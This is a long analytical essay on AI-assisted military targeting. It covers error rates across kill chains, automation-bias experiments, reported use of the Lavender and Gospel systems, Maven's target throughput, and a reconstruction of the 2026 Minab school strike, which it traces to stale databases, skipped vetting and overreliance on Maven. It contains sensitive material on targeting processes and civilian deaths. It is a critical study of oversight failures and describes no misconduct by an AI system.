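Khlaaf describes the kill chain as a series of flawed algorithms that "feed into one another". A chain of five steps, each right 90% of the time, is right only 59% of the time if the errors are independent and a mistake at any step spoils the result. People or later steps may catch some of the mistakes. The story is fiction written by critics of military AI, so it is evidence of how errors could travel through a chain but not of how often they do.

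The study also includes a count, from a recent book on American military AI, of the stages that still involve people. According to Antipov (2026), in *Человек в контуре — только на бумаге*, people took a direct part in only two of six stages in some operations and partly oversaw a third, while the other three ran automatically. In the headline, Antipov attributes four of the six stages to AI, which counts the partly supervised stage as automated.

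The finding covers only some operations, not all armies or even all Maven strikes. Counting stages is also a rough way to measure control. People appear at most stages of Christo's story, but software has already selected, translated and scored the evidence before the analyst sees any of it. Two stages with good information and enough time might give people more control than six stages without them.

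### When another check helps

The value of adding people or software to check a target depends on how rare real targets are and on whether the checks tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose the sensors cover 100,000 objects, of which 100 are real targets. A detector flags 90% of the real targets (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. It therefore flags 90 real targets and 999 of the 99,900 other objects, so only about 8% of its flags are right. Its supplier could still truthfully advertise an accuracy of 99%, because the detector classified 98,991 of the 100,000 objects correctly.

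A second check with the same rates, whose errors are independent of the detector's, would pass 81 of the 90 real targets and about 10 of the 999 false ones. About 89% of the remaining targets would then be real. But if the second check relied on the same bad data as the detector, such as a mislabelled image or an old database entry, it would pass 90% of the false targets as well as 90% of the real ones.

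| Checks | Real targets flagged | False targets flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| Detector and an independent check | 81 | about 10 | 89% |
| Detector and a check that relies on the same bad data | 81 | about 899 | 8% |

A check's value depends on the ratio of the share of real targets it passes to the share of false ones it passes. At the start there is one real target for every 999 other objects. The detector passes 90% of real targets and 1% of false ones, a ratio of 90, so it raises the odds to 90 to 999, or about 1 to 11. An independent check with the same ratio raises them again, to about 8 to 1. The check that relies on the same bad data passes 90% of both, a ratio of 1, so it leaves the odds unchanged while rejecting nine real targets and adding a second approval to the file.

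Most real checks fall somewhere in between. One that passed 30% of the false flags would raise the share of flags that are correct to about 21%. More checks help only to the extent that their errors are independent of those made by earlier checks. Even good checks miss real targets. After two of them, the force has missed 19 of the 100 real targets, and a commander under rocket fire may not accept that.

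Christo's file records that about 20% of his Instagram followers and 30% of his Facebook connections belong to the opposing army, and that he has called its members six times in two weeks. All three figures may simply reflect that he knows soldiers, as many people do in a town at war, yet they are easy to mistake for three separate pieces of evidence.

The same applies to the vehicle by the warehouse. An analyst who glances at the yellow box, a language model that summarises the detection and a commander who reads the summary nominally provide three checks, but these may add very little if they all depend on the word "launcher". Someone who can see the vehicle from the street would add much more, and so might an ordinary source with a different origin. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts hope that software will automatically compare military records with public services such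 as Google Maps and pass any mismatch to a person. Public maps contain many mistakes, but these are unlikely to match the mistakes in a military database.

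## What the person who approves a strike can check

The officer who approves the strike on the vehicle by the warehouse is one more check, but adds little without information beyond the label. The officer also needs time to study that information and enough skill to tell a crane's boom from a launch tube. Extra time helps little without a second source, because the officer can only look at the same picture for longer.

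The officer must also have the authority to refuse a strike and be able to use it without being punished. An officer who rejects a real launcher may have to explain why it later fired on friendly troops, while one who approves a strike on a crane mistaken for a launcher can point to the software, the analyst and the procedure. If a force treats these two mistakes so differently, its officers will learn to approve strikes.

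### Why people stop checking

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two kinds of error that automation bias causes. People make errors of commission when they act on wrong advice, as when an officer approves a strike on a crane because the screen labels it a launcher. They make errors of omission when they fail to act because the system raised no alert. For example, an analyst might overlook a real launcher because no yellow box surrounds it. Bode notes that people defer to machines more readily under pressure and stress, which are normal in war.

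An organisation's procedures can lead a crew to rely too heavily on a machine even if its members are not personally inclined to trust machines. In 2003, failures in the tracking and identification systems of US Patriot air defence missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents partly to an established practice of leaving the system on its automated settings.

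Experiments support the argument that reliable software makes its users less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias among people whose software was consistently accurate than among those whose software varied in accuracy. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on industrial control rooms, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that even motivated people cannot watch an uneventful display effectively for more than about half an hour.

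Bainbridge argued that designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then faces the hardest cases with less practice than before. In targeting, a model might correctly label a hundred lorries in open desert but leave the analyst to identify a half-hidden vehicle in a town. Pfaff adds that mental skills may decay so far that people cannot recover them by the time they need them.

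*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* reports a 2025 experiment on finding undersea threats. Software that pointed out possible targets did not help participants detect more of them when they were alert, but their performance with it did not fall as they tired. Fatigue did make participants more confident in their false alarms. An exhausted officer may therefore be a poor judge of when to ask for a second opinion.

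### What happens when the advice is wrong

Horowitz and Kahn tested how far people follow advice in a survey experiment published in 2024. They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, participants then saw a recommendation attributed to an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The recommendations were right or wrong at random.

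Participants switched their answers after AI advice in 23% of cases. With other factors held constant, the predicted chance of switching was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for those who knew a little more and 16% for those who knew most. This fits the idea that a little knowledge makes people overconfident. But switching was sometimes the right choice, and participants had got only about half of their practice rounds right, so many of them had good reason to want help.

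In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, using only rounds in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjusting for factors such as age, sex and knowledge of AI. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested as when it was described as still in testing, a difference that barely affected the public.

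These results suggest that training helps, but they don't show which part of the cadets' education made the difference. The cadets were also taking a 12-minute survey for a little course credit. None had months of experience with the adviser or a queue of targets waiting.

People did much worse in a simulation reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants saw eight images in quick succession, each marked as showing enemies or civilians, and then had to recall how one had been marked. A robot gave its opinion, and participants decided whether to fire a missile. The robot warned them that it could be wrong, and it agreed or disagreed with them at random.

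When the robot disagreed with them, the 135 participants in the first experiment reversed their identification 58% of the time, and the 423 in the second did so 67% of the time. In those rounds, accuracy fell from 72% to 54% in the first experiment and from 65% to 41% in the second, which is worse than guessing at random. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see a recommendation. But their participants had already answered before the robot disagreed, so answering first is not enough to stop people from deferring to it.

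The two studies measure different things, but it probably matters a great deal that the cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory to check the robot's opinion against. Participants who were less sure of their memory deferred to the robot more often. An officer who sees only the word "launcher" is more like Holbrook's participants than like the cadets.

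Professional experience helps reviewers catch an AI's errors, but not enough to make review safe. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced, although they could see the whole image.

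Showing people more information may not help them catch bad advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested several ways of presenting AI advice in a civilian task where the advice was right 75% of the time. Richer displays changed how often participants followed the advice but did not help them tell right advice from wrong. Overall, participants rejected about 28% of the right advice and 39% of the wrong advice. Of the advice they accepted, 78% was right, only three percentage points more than if they had accepted everything. Targeting staffs may do better, but a force that relies on human review should measure how often its reviewers reject right advice and how often they reject wrong advice.

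### Lavender and the Gospel

One disputed account of human review in war concerns two Israeli systems, the Gospel and Lavender. The journalist Yuval Abraham published it in +972 Magazine and Local Call in November 2023 and April 2024, citing current and former intelligence officers. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to attack. Lavender reportedly rates residents of Gaza on how likely they are to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that a targeting machine had produced 100 targets a day in the 2021 Gaza war, compared with the roughly 50 a year that staff had once found.

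The six officers Abraham interviewed about Lavender said it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. Staff had checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90% of them correct, which is the source of the 10% error rate. The army then let officers adopt the lists with little further checking. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The officers also said the army often bombed these men at home and, for a time, accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior fighter.

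If the account is accurate, the content of the check was a bigger problem than its length. Confirming a target's sex would have removed hardly any of the people Lavender wrongly marked, since most of them would also have been men. A 10% error rate across the whole list of 37,000 would mean about 3,700 people were wrongly marked. A closer check was feasible, since 100 analysts working eight hours a day could have spent 20 minutes on each name in just over two weeks. But they could still have missed many errors if they had consulted only the data that Lavender used.

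The Israeli military denied the central claims, saying that it did not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it met the legal definition. Neither the directives nor the accounts of a few anonymous officers show what analysts across the army did when they had dozens of names to clear.

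Kahn and colleagues call the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike "likely incorrect". Citing a *Washington Post* investigation from December 2024, they say that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. If so, commanders bear more of the responsibility, but this does not show how long anyone spent reviewing a name. Outsiders do not know how common the 20-second reviews were, what other checks followed them, how the staff judged the sample, or how many people died because of a wrong entry. The army could settle much of this by publishing its review records.

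### Staff, targets and time

Maven's best-known efficiency figure, that a staff of about 20 matched one of more than 2,000, comes from a single brief by Probasco, published in August 2024 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSIS, Kahn and colleagues and a July 2026 CSET report all cite Probasco for it. The brief is based on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors and on a visit to an exercise. It concentrates on how the Army built the system and leaves out operational details, so it gives no count of how many targets were correct. Kahn and colleagues write that Maven cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100, which seems to treat a ratio of staff sizes as a ratio of speeds.

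Probasco also reports a goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. If all 20 people in a cell did nothing but make these decisions, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. Most of them would be doing other work, and the few with authority to approve would have far less time.

GZERO Media (2026) gives more recent figures from the journalist Katrina Manson, who says that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. Neither figure is a count of strikes. If 20 reviewers each worked eight hours a day, they could spend almost ten minutes on each target at the earlier rate, but less than two at the later one. The force would need about 100 reviewers to keep the review time at almost ten minutes, which would cancel much of the saving in staff.

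Manson also describes an artillery targeter who was sceptical of Maven at first but later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little insight into why the software had flagged each target. He may have been right every time, but no one could tell from a record of his clicks, because accepting bad targets without checking them would leave the same record as carefully reviewing good ones.

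Planning software creates a similar problem. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* describes a trial in which two suppliers' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At one minute per solution, a person would need more than 100 hours to read one program's output. A commander would have to rely on the software, or on another program, to choose which few to read. The programs were about as accurate as people, but Breaking Defense (2025) points out that subtle errors in such plans are harder to catch and take more expertise to correct.

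### People also make mistakes without AI

On 29 August 2021, US forces in Kabul watched a white Toyota by drone for about eight hours, believing its driver was preparing an attack for the Islamic State. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group and had been loading water containers. The strike killed ten civilians, including seven children. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, the law professor Rebecca Crootof (2026) attributes the strike to confirmation bias, the tendency to read ambiguous facts as support for what one already believes.

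The crews had far more time than the officer in Abraham's account, but nobody had the job of arguing that the car was harmless. The US Air Force's inspector general later recommended giving someone that job. AI on the drone's feed might have spotted a child near the car, and a member of the Maven team said it would have saved the victims. But a model that labels cars and containers would not have shown whom Ahmadi worked for, though a phone call to his employer could have.

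Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents that found that misidentification caused half of all cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan. Software that identified people and vehicles better than tired staff could therefore save many lives, if commanders did not respond by striking far more often.

AI can also outperform people at planning. The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that in a 2025 experiment people took about 19 minutes to produce plans, and 48% of the plans were viable. The best AI tool took under a minute, and 97% of its plans were viable. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) adds that there were several AI tools and that Air Force training does not usually cover the scenario used. People may do better on problems they have trained for, but many problems in war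 are unfamiliar.

People can also harm themselves and others by rejecting good advice. Kahn and colleagues report that both cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that distrust was more common than automation bias. That figure probably overstates distrust. The study counted people as rejecting advice if they kept their first answer, and its 516 rounds for the cadets are about as many as one would expect if it included rounds in which the AI agreed with that answer, where keeping it meant following the advice. The civilian participants who rejected 28% of correct advice are better evidence that the problem exists.

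The destruction of Iran Air Flight 655 shows how hard it can be to tell the two biases apart. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down the airliner, killing 290 people. Kahn and colleagues say the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified it as civilian and the crew rejected the identification. Crootof says Aegis mislabelled it as a fighter and the crew deferred to the label. The US Navy's inquiry found that the recorded data showed a climbing aircraft with a civilian transponder code, while crew members reported a descending fighter. That suggests the crew's expectations mattered more than trust or distrust of the machine.

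Software could give people more time to examine such contradictions. If analysts used to spend nearly all their time gathering data, as Maven's founder says, even a modest cut in that work would allow much longer reviews. The commander decides whether to use the saved time for these reviews or for finding more targets, and armed forces have mostly advertised the increase in targets.

### What the human in the loop is for

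In the earlier paper *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof and two other law professors, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, argued that laws often require a human in the loop without deciding what that person should do. They listed nine possible roles, which the table applies to a strike.

| Role | What the person does | What the role requires in targeting |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catches errors, bias and unusual cases | Independent information, time and skill |
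| Resilience | Stops the system or takes over when it fails | A working means of stopping the strike, and practice without the software |
| Justificatory | Gives reasons for the decision | Access to the evidence behind the recommendation |
| Dignitary | Treats those affected as human beings | Enough time and information to consider who they are |
| Accountability | Answers for the result | Real influence over it, and a record of what the screen showed |
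| Stand-in | Shows that a human took part | Little more than presence |
| Friction | Slows the process down | Permission to delay, and protection from pressure to keep pace |
| Warm body | Keeps a job in human hands | A post |
| Interface | Helps others to use and understand the system | Knowledge of its limits, and contact with its users |

Some of these roles conflict. A force that buys software to strike faster will not welcome an officer whose job is to slow it down, and an officer who must justify each decision in writing will approve fewer targets. One person may also be unable to fill several roles, because someone who helped build the case for a target will find it hard to correct that case. This is a reason to have somebody outside the targeting cell correct it.

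An officer who clicks "accept" every few seconds fulfils a promise that a human will approve every strike. That officer is only a stand-in, but may still have to answer for the result. The promise does not specify any of the more demanding roles. Armed forces can test whether their officers do more than this by adding known false targets, such as cranes labelled as launchers, to an exercise at wartime pace. They can then count how many false targets the officers reject and how many real ones they reject by mistake, and check what happens to officers who held up the queue.

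## The Minab school strike, step by step

On 28 February 2026, the first morning of the war, a US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. US databases still listed the building as part of a naval base, and an officer approving a strike can often check little beyond such records. The building had not moved, it had been separate from the base for about ten years, and the school had a website, so identifying it was not like having to make out a blurred vehicle in 20 seconds.

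The US military has said little about the attack in public. In May, Admiral Cooper of Central Command told Congress that the attack "correlated" with a US strike but would not say that the United States was responsible, according to Airwars's casualty record (2026). Nearly everything else about how the mistake happened comes from anonymous officials.

### The attack and the death toll

The first bombs fell on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m. When the news reached Minab, school staff began phoning parents to ask them to collect their children, as the Associated Press reports in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. Many parents later said they had half an hour's notice or less. One teacher, Nasim Neyestani, called the parents of her 22 pupils, and 14 of the children got away in time. She took the other eight to the prayer room, which the school's administrators thought safer.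 The first missile struck at around 11:20, and a second followed within about a minute. Neyestani and the eight children died in the prayer room.

Weapons experts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a long-range cruise missile. The investigative group Bellingcat matched a video of a Tomahawk strike to the base next to the school. The United States is the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks. The video came from an Iranian news agency, but the preliminary US finding is consistent with it. President Trump has said "I don't think it was us", without offering evidence for another explanation.

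Airwars counts at least two missile hits on the school, and Iran's education ministry says there were three. Amnesty International (2026) found that the school building took a direct hit, as did 12 structures in the adjacent compound. A stray missile is therefore unlikely. Someone had probably assigned the school its own aim point, treating it as part of the base.

The death toll is also in dispute. Iranian state media soon settled on 168. Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) records an early statement from the judiciary's news agency that at least 110 schoolchildren had died, 66 boys and 54 girls, although those figures add up to 120. AFP's *What we know about the strike on an Iran school* (2026) notes that its reporters could not reach the site to check any of this. On 9 April the Minab prosecutor lowered the total to 156 after DNA tests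 on remains that families could not recognise. That count consists of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a fetus.

Airwars independently used public sources to identify 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or under. It puts the toll at 157 to 168, though an older passage in the same record gives a minimum of 152. American sources have often used higher figures. A letter from Democratic senators, published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), cites at least 175 reported deaths, and Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) gives about 180. The highest figures may come from a version of the Iranian toll that counts 168 children plus 14 adults. The Airwars range is the best supported, because it is based on named victims and the prosecutor's revised count is within one death of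 its lower end. Boys had classes on the ground floor, and the prosecutor counted more boys than girls among the dead, although many reports call the building a girls' school.

### How a school stayed on a target list

The building once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's parallel military force. Satellite images reviewed by NPR show that it was walled off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. By 2018 the images showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch. Reuters found the school in a local business listing, and the school's website had photographs of children in class.

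In *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, the blogger dolos guesses at how the building became a target. Before 2013, the whole compound was a legitimate target. US planners probably gave it an entry in their worldwide target database, set aim points on individual buildings, and put them in a standing plan for war with Iran. Staff would then have reviewed the plan periodically without rebuilding it from scratch. Dolos seems to know the process, and the guess fits the reporting that has come out since.

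In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed. The analyst recorded this in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, according to a Bloomberg report that the Los Angeles Times carried in June 2026 and that The Decoder summarises. An unnamed US official told the Associated Press that the analyst had identified the building as a school, but that the people who developed targets did not know about the finding. Other accounts say only that the analyst noted changes or doubted the classification. Such a note would have called for a closer look, while identifying the building as a school should have taken it off the target list at once.

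The official database is the Defense Intelligence Agency's Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB). It dates from the 1980s, and staff still enter much of its data by hand. Its more automated successor, MARS, is years behind schedule. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. The data was also known to be old. In the mid-2010s, some target records for Syria were 10 or 20 years old.

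Staff reviewed the Minab building several times after 2019 and left its entry unchanged. The office of Senator Kaine (2026) released a letter asking the Pentagon why the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". Revalidation may have meant confirming only that the entry was complete and the building still stood.

The New York Times reported that the imagery behind the target was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. The painted walls and the pitch were visible from space a year before that. If both reports are right, even the old pictures probably showed signs of a school, and the usual explanation, "outdated data", may understate the failure. In that case, either nobody checked the pictures for signs of a school, or the one person who did had no effective way to tell the others.

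### From the list to the missile

Officers at Central Command used old data from the Defense Intelligence Agency to create the target coordinates, according to people briefed on the preliminary inquiry. The New York Times reported their account in a story that the Oman Observer reprinted as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026). A source gave The Washington Post (2026) a similar account, attributing the strike to a probable intelligence error on the target list.

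The fullest description of the normal procedure is in Albergotti (2026), *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, a Semafor report that draws on former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. The compound would have been a deliberate target, taken from a list that Central Command maintains. Military lawyers examine that list and would have removed anything labelled as a school. Reviewers would have looked at the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they noticed something odd, they would normally have asked for a computer-vision check that compares old and new images pixel by pixel.

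Nobody has said whether anyone asked for that check at Minab. But the order of the steps is a weakness either way, because the software best able to notice a new wall would run only after a person became suspicious, and a person looking at an old record had no particular reason to be suspicious.

Target vetting could have caught the mistake even if no one suspected an error. But vetting is optional in US doctrine, and it is not clear whether Central Command asked for it before the attack. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Yet Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, suggests that commanders were willing to skip safeguards. CNN's sources say that the databases carried warnings that intelligence about possible targets in Iran was severely out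 of date, and that senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes anyway. Two of the sources attributed this to "expediency" in the rush to supply targets for the start of the war.

This is compatible with the official's statement that target developers did not know about the school. The commanders could have known that a record was old without knowing what the building had become. Vetting is meant to catch such changes, but it would have worked here only if the vetters had checked sources other than MIDB, because its entry identified the site as a naval base.

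Maven's role is the hardest part to establish. US forces used it throughout the campaign, but the building seems to have been on a target list for years before the war, and Albergotti's sources said that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, not fixed ones it already knows. Klare, however, writes that the school had been added to "an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision", citing Central Command's preliminary assessment. He also calls AI's role in the strike unclear in the same article, and no other account of the inquiry supports the claim. Planners may have listed the building long before the war, and Maven may later have ranked it or matched it to a weapon, which some people might loosely describe as generating the list.

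American media reported in September that Pentagon investigators had found that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV. Unnamed officials said these staff had expected the system to flag outdated or inconsistent information about a target. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence.

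If that is accurate, the staff made an error of omission by taking the absence of a warning as a sign that somebody, or something, had checked. The software's maker did not regard the check as its job. It is unclear how this fits with CNN's account, in which the databases did hold warnings and commanders proceeded despite them. Different people may have seen different screens, or Maven may not have passed on what the databases contained.

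### An inquiry without a published report

In the first accounts of the inquiry, in March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they called "human error in wartime". A week later, Albergotti went further and argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since even an internet search could have revealed the school. The June account focused instead on the unconnected databases. The September account, which the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026) credits to Bloomberg, lists old intelligence, late updates to satellite images and excessive trust in AI.

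These accounts conflict less than their headlines do. Each adds part of the chain, and none retracts an earlier part. The September account deserves more weight on Maven because it reports what investigators concluded after interviewing those involved, whereas the March sources spoke within three weeks of the strike. But it also reached the public through officials who chose what to disclose, and outsiders cannot compare it with the document.

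The inquiry has moved slowly. *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) reported on 11 March that the military had opened a formal investigation after a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault. A general from outside Central Command led the investigation and reportedly submitted a first version of the report in April, which Central Command then kept. In May Cooper said the work was "coming to an end". In June, according to an Associated Press story on WOKV, senators drafted a bill that would withhold much of the travel money for defense secretary Pete Hegseth's office until Congress received the unredacted findings.

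CNN's sources also say the military never ordered the third stage of its usual damage assessment, in which analysts go through all the available images and intelligence. The first two stages had pointed to US responsibility within a week. One US official defended the omission, saying the formal investigation was meant to replace the third stage. Another source said both could have gone ahead together. What investigators learned from their interviews might have helped commanders who were still using the same databases to bomb Iran, but according to the sources, Central Command let only a handful of officers see it.

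In October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the report would not be released until after the midterm elections of 3 November at the earliest. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) adds that the report had been nearly finished for months. The Pentagon does not appear to have published it since. By comparison, the Pentagon admitted responsibility for the 2021 Kabul drone strike and gave details in less than a month.

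### Who could have prevented the strike

As with the hypothetical strike on the drilling rig, one can ask whether each participant could have changed the outcome by acting differently. The answers here are provisional because most depend on anonymous accounts.

| Participant | A different act | Would it have prevented the strike? | Could the participant have known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst in 2019 | Get the change into MIDB | Probably | Yes about the building, but perhaps not that the note would go no further |
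| Managers of the databases | Link the analyst's tool to MIDB, or finish MARS | Probably | Yes about the general weakness, not about this school |
| Staff who revalidated the target | Compare the entry with newer images or public listings | Yes | Yes |
| Central Command's target staff | Check the building before setting coordinates | Yes | Yes, had they looked beyond the entry |
| Military lawyers | Ask how old the evidence was | Possibly | Unclear, since nobody has described their file |
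| Senior commanders | Heed the warnings and order vetting | Probably, if the vetters used fresh sources | Yes, if CNN's sources are right |
| Palantir and those who set up Maven | Make the system flag old or conflicting records | Possibly | Partly: they could have asked what users expected of it |
| Missile crew | Refuse to fire | Hardly, as another crew could have fired | No |

Several of these people could probably have prevented the strike on their own, and some had more than one chance over seven years. So none of them was the only cause, and each can truthfully say that somebody else could have stopped it.

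The commanders still stand out because, if CNN's sources are right, they had a warning and the authority to act on it. The analyst had done at least part of the job by writing the note, and those who revalidated the target may have faithfully followed a poor procedure. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and he could barely find people for such posts as early as 2017. So the commanders may not have had enough staff to check every old entry in time. But they could have struck fewer targets on the first day, and the United States and Israel had chosen when to begin.

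The table leaves out Iran, which put a primary school beside a working military base. A school elsewhere would have been safer. But the children had no say in where their school was, and US planners needed only to find out that it was there to avoid hitting it.

### Why neither "AI" nor "human error" is enough

The mistake started with a hand-kept database from the 1980s, and it would have been the same if the records had been on paper. Saying that AI bombed the school leaves out most of what happened. On the present evidence, no model labelled the building a barracks. If no model was used to recognise objects, Maven's modest accuracy at that task has little bearing on the strike.

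"Human error" leaves out as much. It suggests a lapse by one person, but the record describes a note that could not be transferred between two programs, a replacement system that was years late, and reviews that confirmed an entry without testing it. These were human failures, but of a kind that institutions build into their equipment. If the September findings hold, the phrase also hides how Maven changed its users' habits. The staff made a human error by expecting a warning, but they would not have made it without a system that seemed able to give one.

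An essay reposted by Palestina Komitee, a Dutch campaign group, comes closer, arguing that some people failed to update a database and others "built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal". But the military could have hit a fixed building on a prepared list without any AI, as it has often done. In 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after US databases failed to show its location. The system's speed probably increased the number of old entries that led to strikes on one day and reduced the time available to review each.

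Albergotti's argument that AI could have prevented the attack is also reasonable, within limits. Software that compared every target with recent images and public listings would have had a good chance of finding a school with a website. The same software would have found nothing if it had checked only MIDB, and a language model asked to summarise the MIDB entry would have described the site as a naval facility. Prevention depends on which sources people connect to the software and whether anyone must respond to its alerts. Even accurate warnings will not help much if commanders can bypass them to save time.

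### One strike and the overall error rate

We cannot tell from this case whether AI makes mistaken strikes more or less common. Cooper told senators there was "one active civilian casualty investigation from the 13,629 munitions" used, The Intercept (2026) reports. That ratio, about 0.007%, counts investigations, and a force that investigates less will appear to make fewer mistakes. Cooper said his staff had examined 39 incidents listed by the New York Times and matched only Minab to a US strike. Officials who spoke to The Intercept expected hundreds of cases from Iran, and Central Command's civilian-harm team had by then shrunk from ten people to one. The number of munitions is also a poor denominator, because several may hit one target.

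Even a reliable count would need a baseline, and earlier wars had different targets, weapons and rules. The targets in this war included both fixed sites from old lists and moving targets that software helped to find. The Minab school was a fixed site from an old list, so the strike provides little evidence of how often AI mistakes one vehicle for another.

The number of mistakes also depends on how many targets a force strikes. If AI halves the share of targets that are wrong but lets a force strike ten times as many, the force can correctly claim to be twice as accurate while making five times as many mistakes. To find out whether something like this happened in Iran, investigators would need to know what each strike hit, and they would need the records of AI use that the US military says it lacks.

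## Learning by fielding unfinished systems

The Minab strike began with a record that nobody had corrected for years. Armed forces, by contrast, want to correct faults in their software within weeks or even days. They field a system early, record what happens, change the software, the data or their own tactics, and field it again.

Suppose an army gives one unit a model that labels missile launchers. Within a week, analysts report that it keeps labelling mobile cranes as launchers. The engineers could add a category for cranes or retrain the model on more pictures of them. The unit could also change its tactics by taking a second look at anything the model labels a launcher near a building site. The unit then uses the changed system for another week to see whether the problem has gone.

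Under traditional procurement, officials write a list of requirements, a company builds the system, and testers check it against the list before any unit uses it. If the list does not mention cranes, the problem may not appear until the army has bought the system, and fixing it may take a new contract.

### The case for prototype warfare

Prototype warfare means putting unfinished technology into the field and improving it through use. Hoijtink (2022), in *‘Prototype warfare’*, traces the term to a 1998 book by Robert Leonhard, a US Army officer. Leonhard argued that mass production suited an age of slower technical change, and that future armies would do better with small batches of equipment made for particular missions. Twenty years later Jack Shanahan, the general in charge of Project Maven, used the term for the approach that Maven was meant to start.

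Toby Whitmarsh and Arnel David, two officers working with the British Army, argued in 2019 in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, that commanders should take calculated risks "with a higher than normal tolerance for failure". They called deployed operations "the ultimate laboratories for innovation". In their best example, a new enemy tactic had stopped a force in the Middle East from moving freely. The unit asked widely for ideas, then tested and fielded a combination of sensors and robotics that let it move freely again. Whitmarsh and David write that this "undoubtedly saved lives", but they withhold the details for security reasons, so outsiders can't check the claim.

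The example shows why speed can matter morally as well as militarily. Soldiers may die during the years it takes to fully test a device when an imperfect version might have saved them, and those deaths will not appear in any report on the device's faults.

Kaushal and Louth (2026), in *Prototype Warfare in the Maritime Domain*, apply the argument to the Royal Navy. They think British procurement favours assurance over speed, partly because the official responsible for a programme can be personally liable if it goes wrong. They propose that sailors regularly use immature equipment and send the data back to its makers. They call these sailors "prosumers" because they consume a product and also help to produce it. Private investors would pay for the early prototypes, and the state would produce the successful ones in quantity.

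Kaushal and Louth also argue that small failures can prevent large ones. A market stays healthy even though many of its firms fail, because each failure is contained and other firms learn from it. Similarly, a navy that tries ten cheap underwater drones and scraps eight has lost little, while one that spends a decade on a single design may discover its main flaw in battle. They cite evidence that costs fell in US defence projects that had tested a prototype in realistic conditions before the formal programme began.

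Subsea Craft, the company in the paper's case study, supported the research, and Louth is one of its directors, though the paper went through blind peer review. Kaushal and Louth are frank about what can go wrong. In the late nineteenth century, French naval reformers bet on torpedo boats and left their country with what one admiral called "a fleet of experiments". Kaushal and Louth warn of "mutation without selection", in which a navy keeps producing new prototypes but has no tests hard enough to show which ones to drop.

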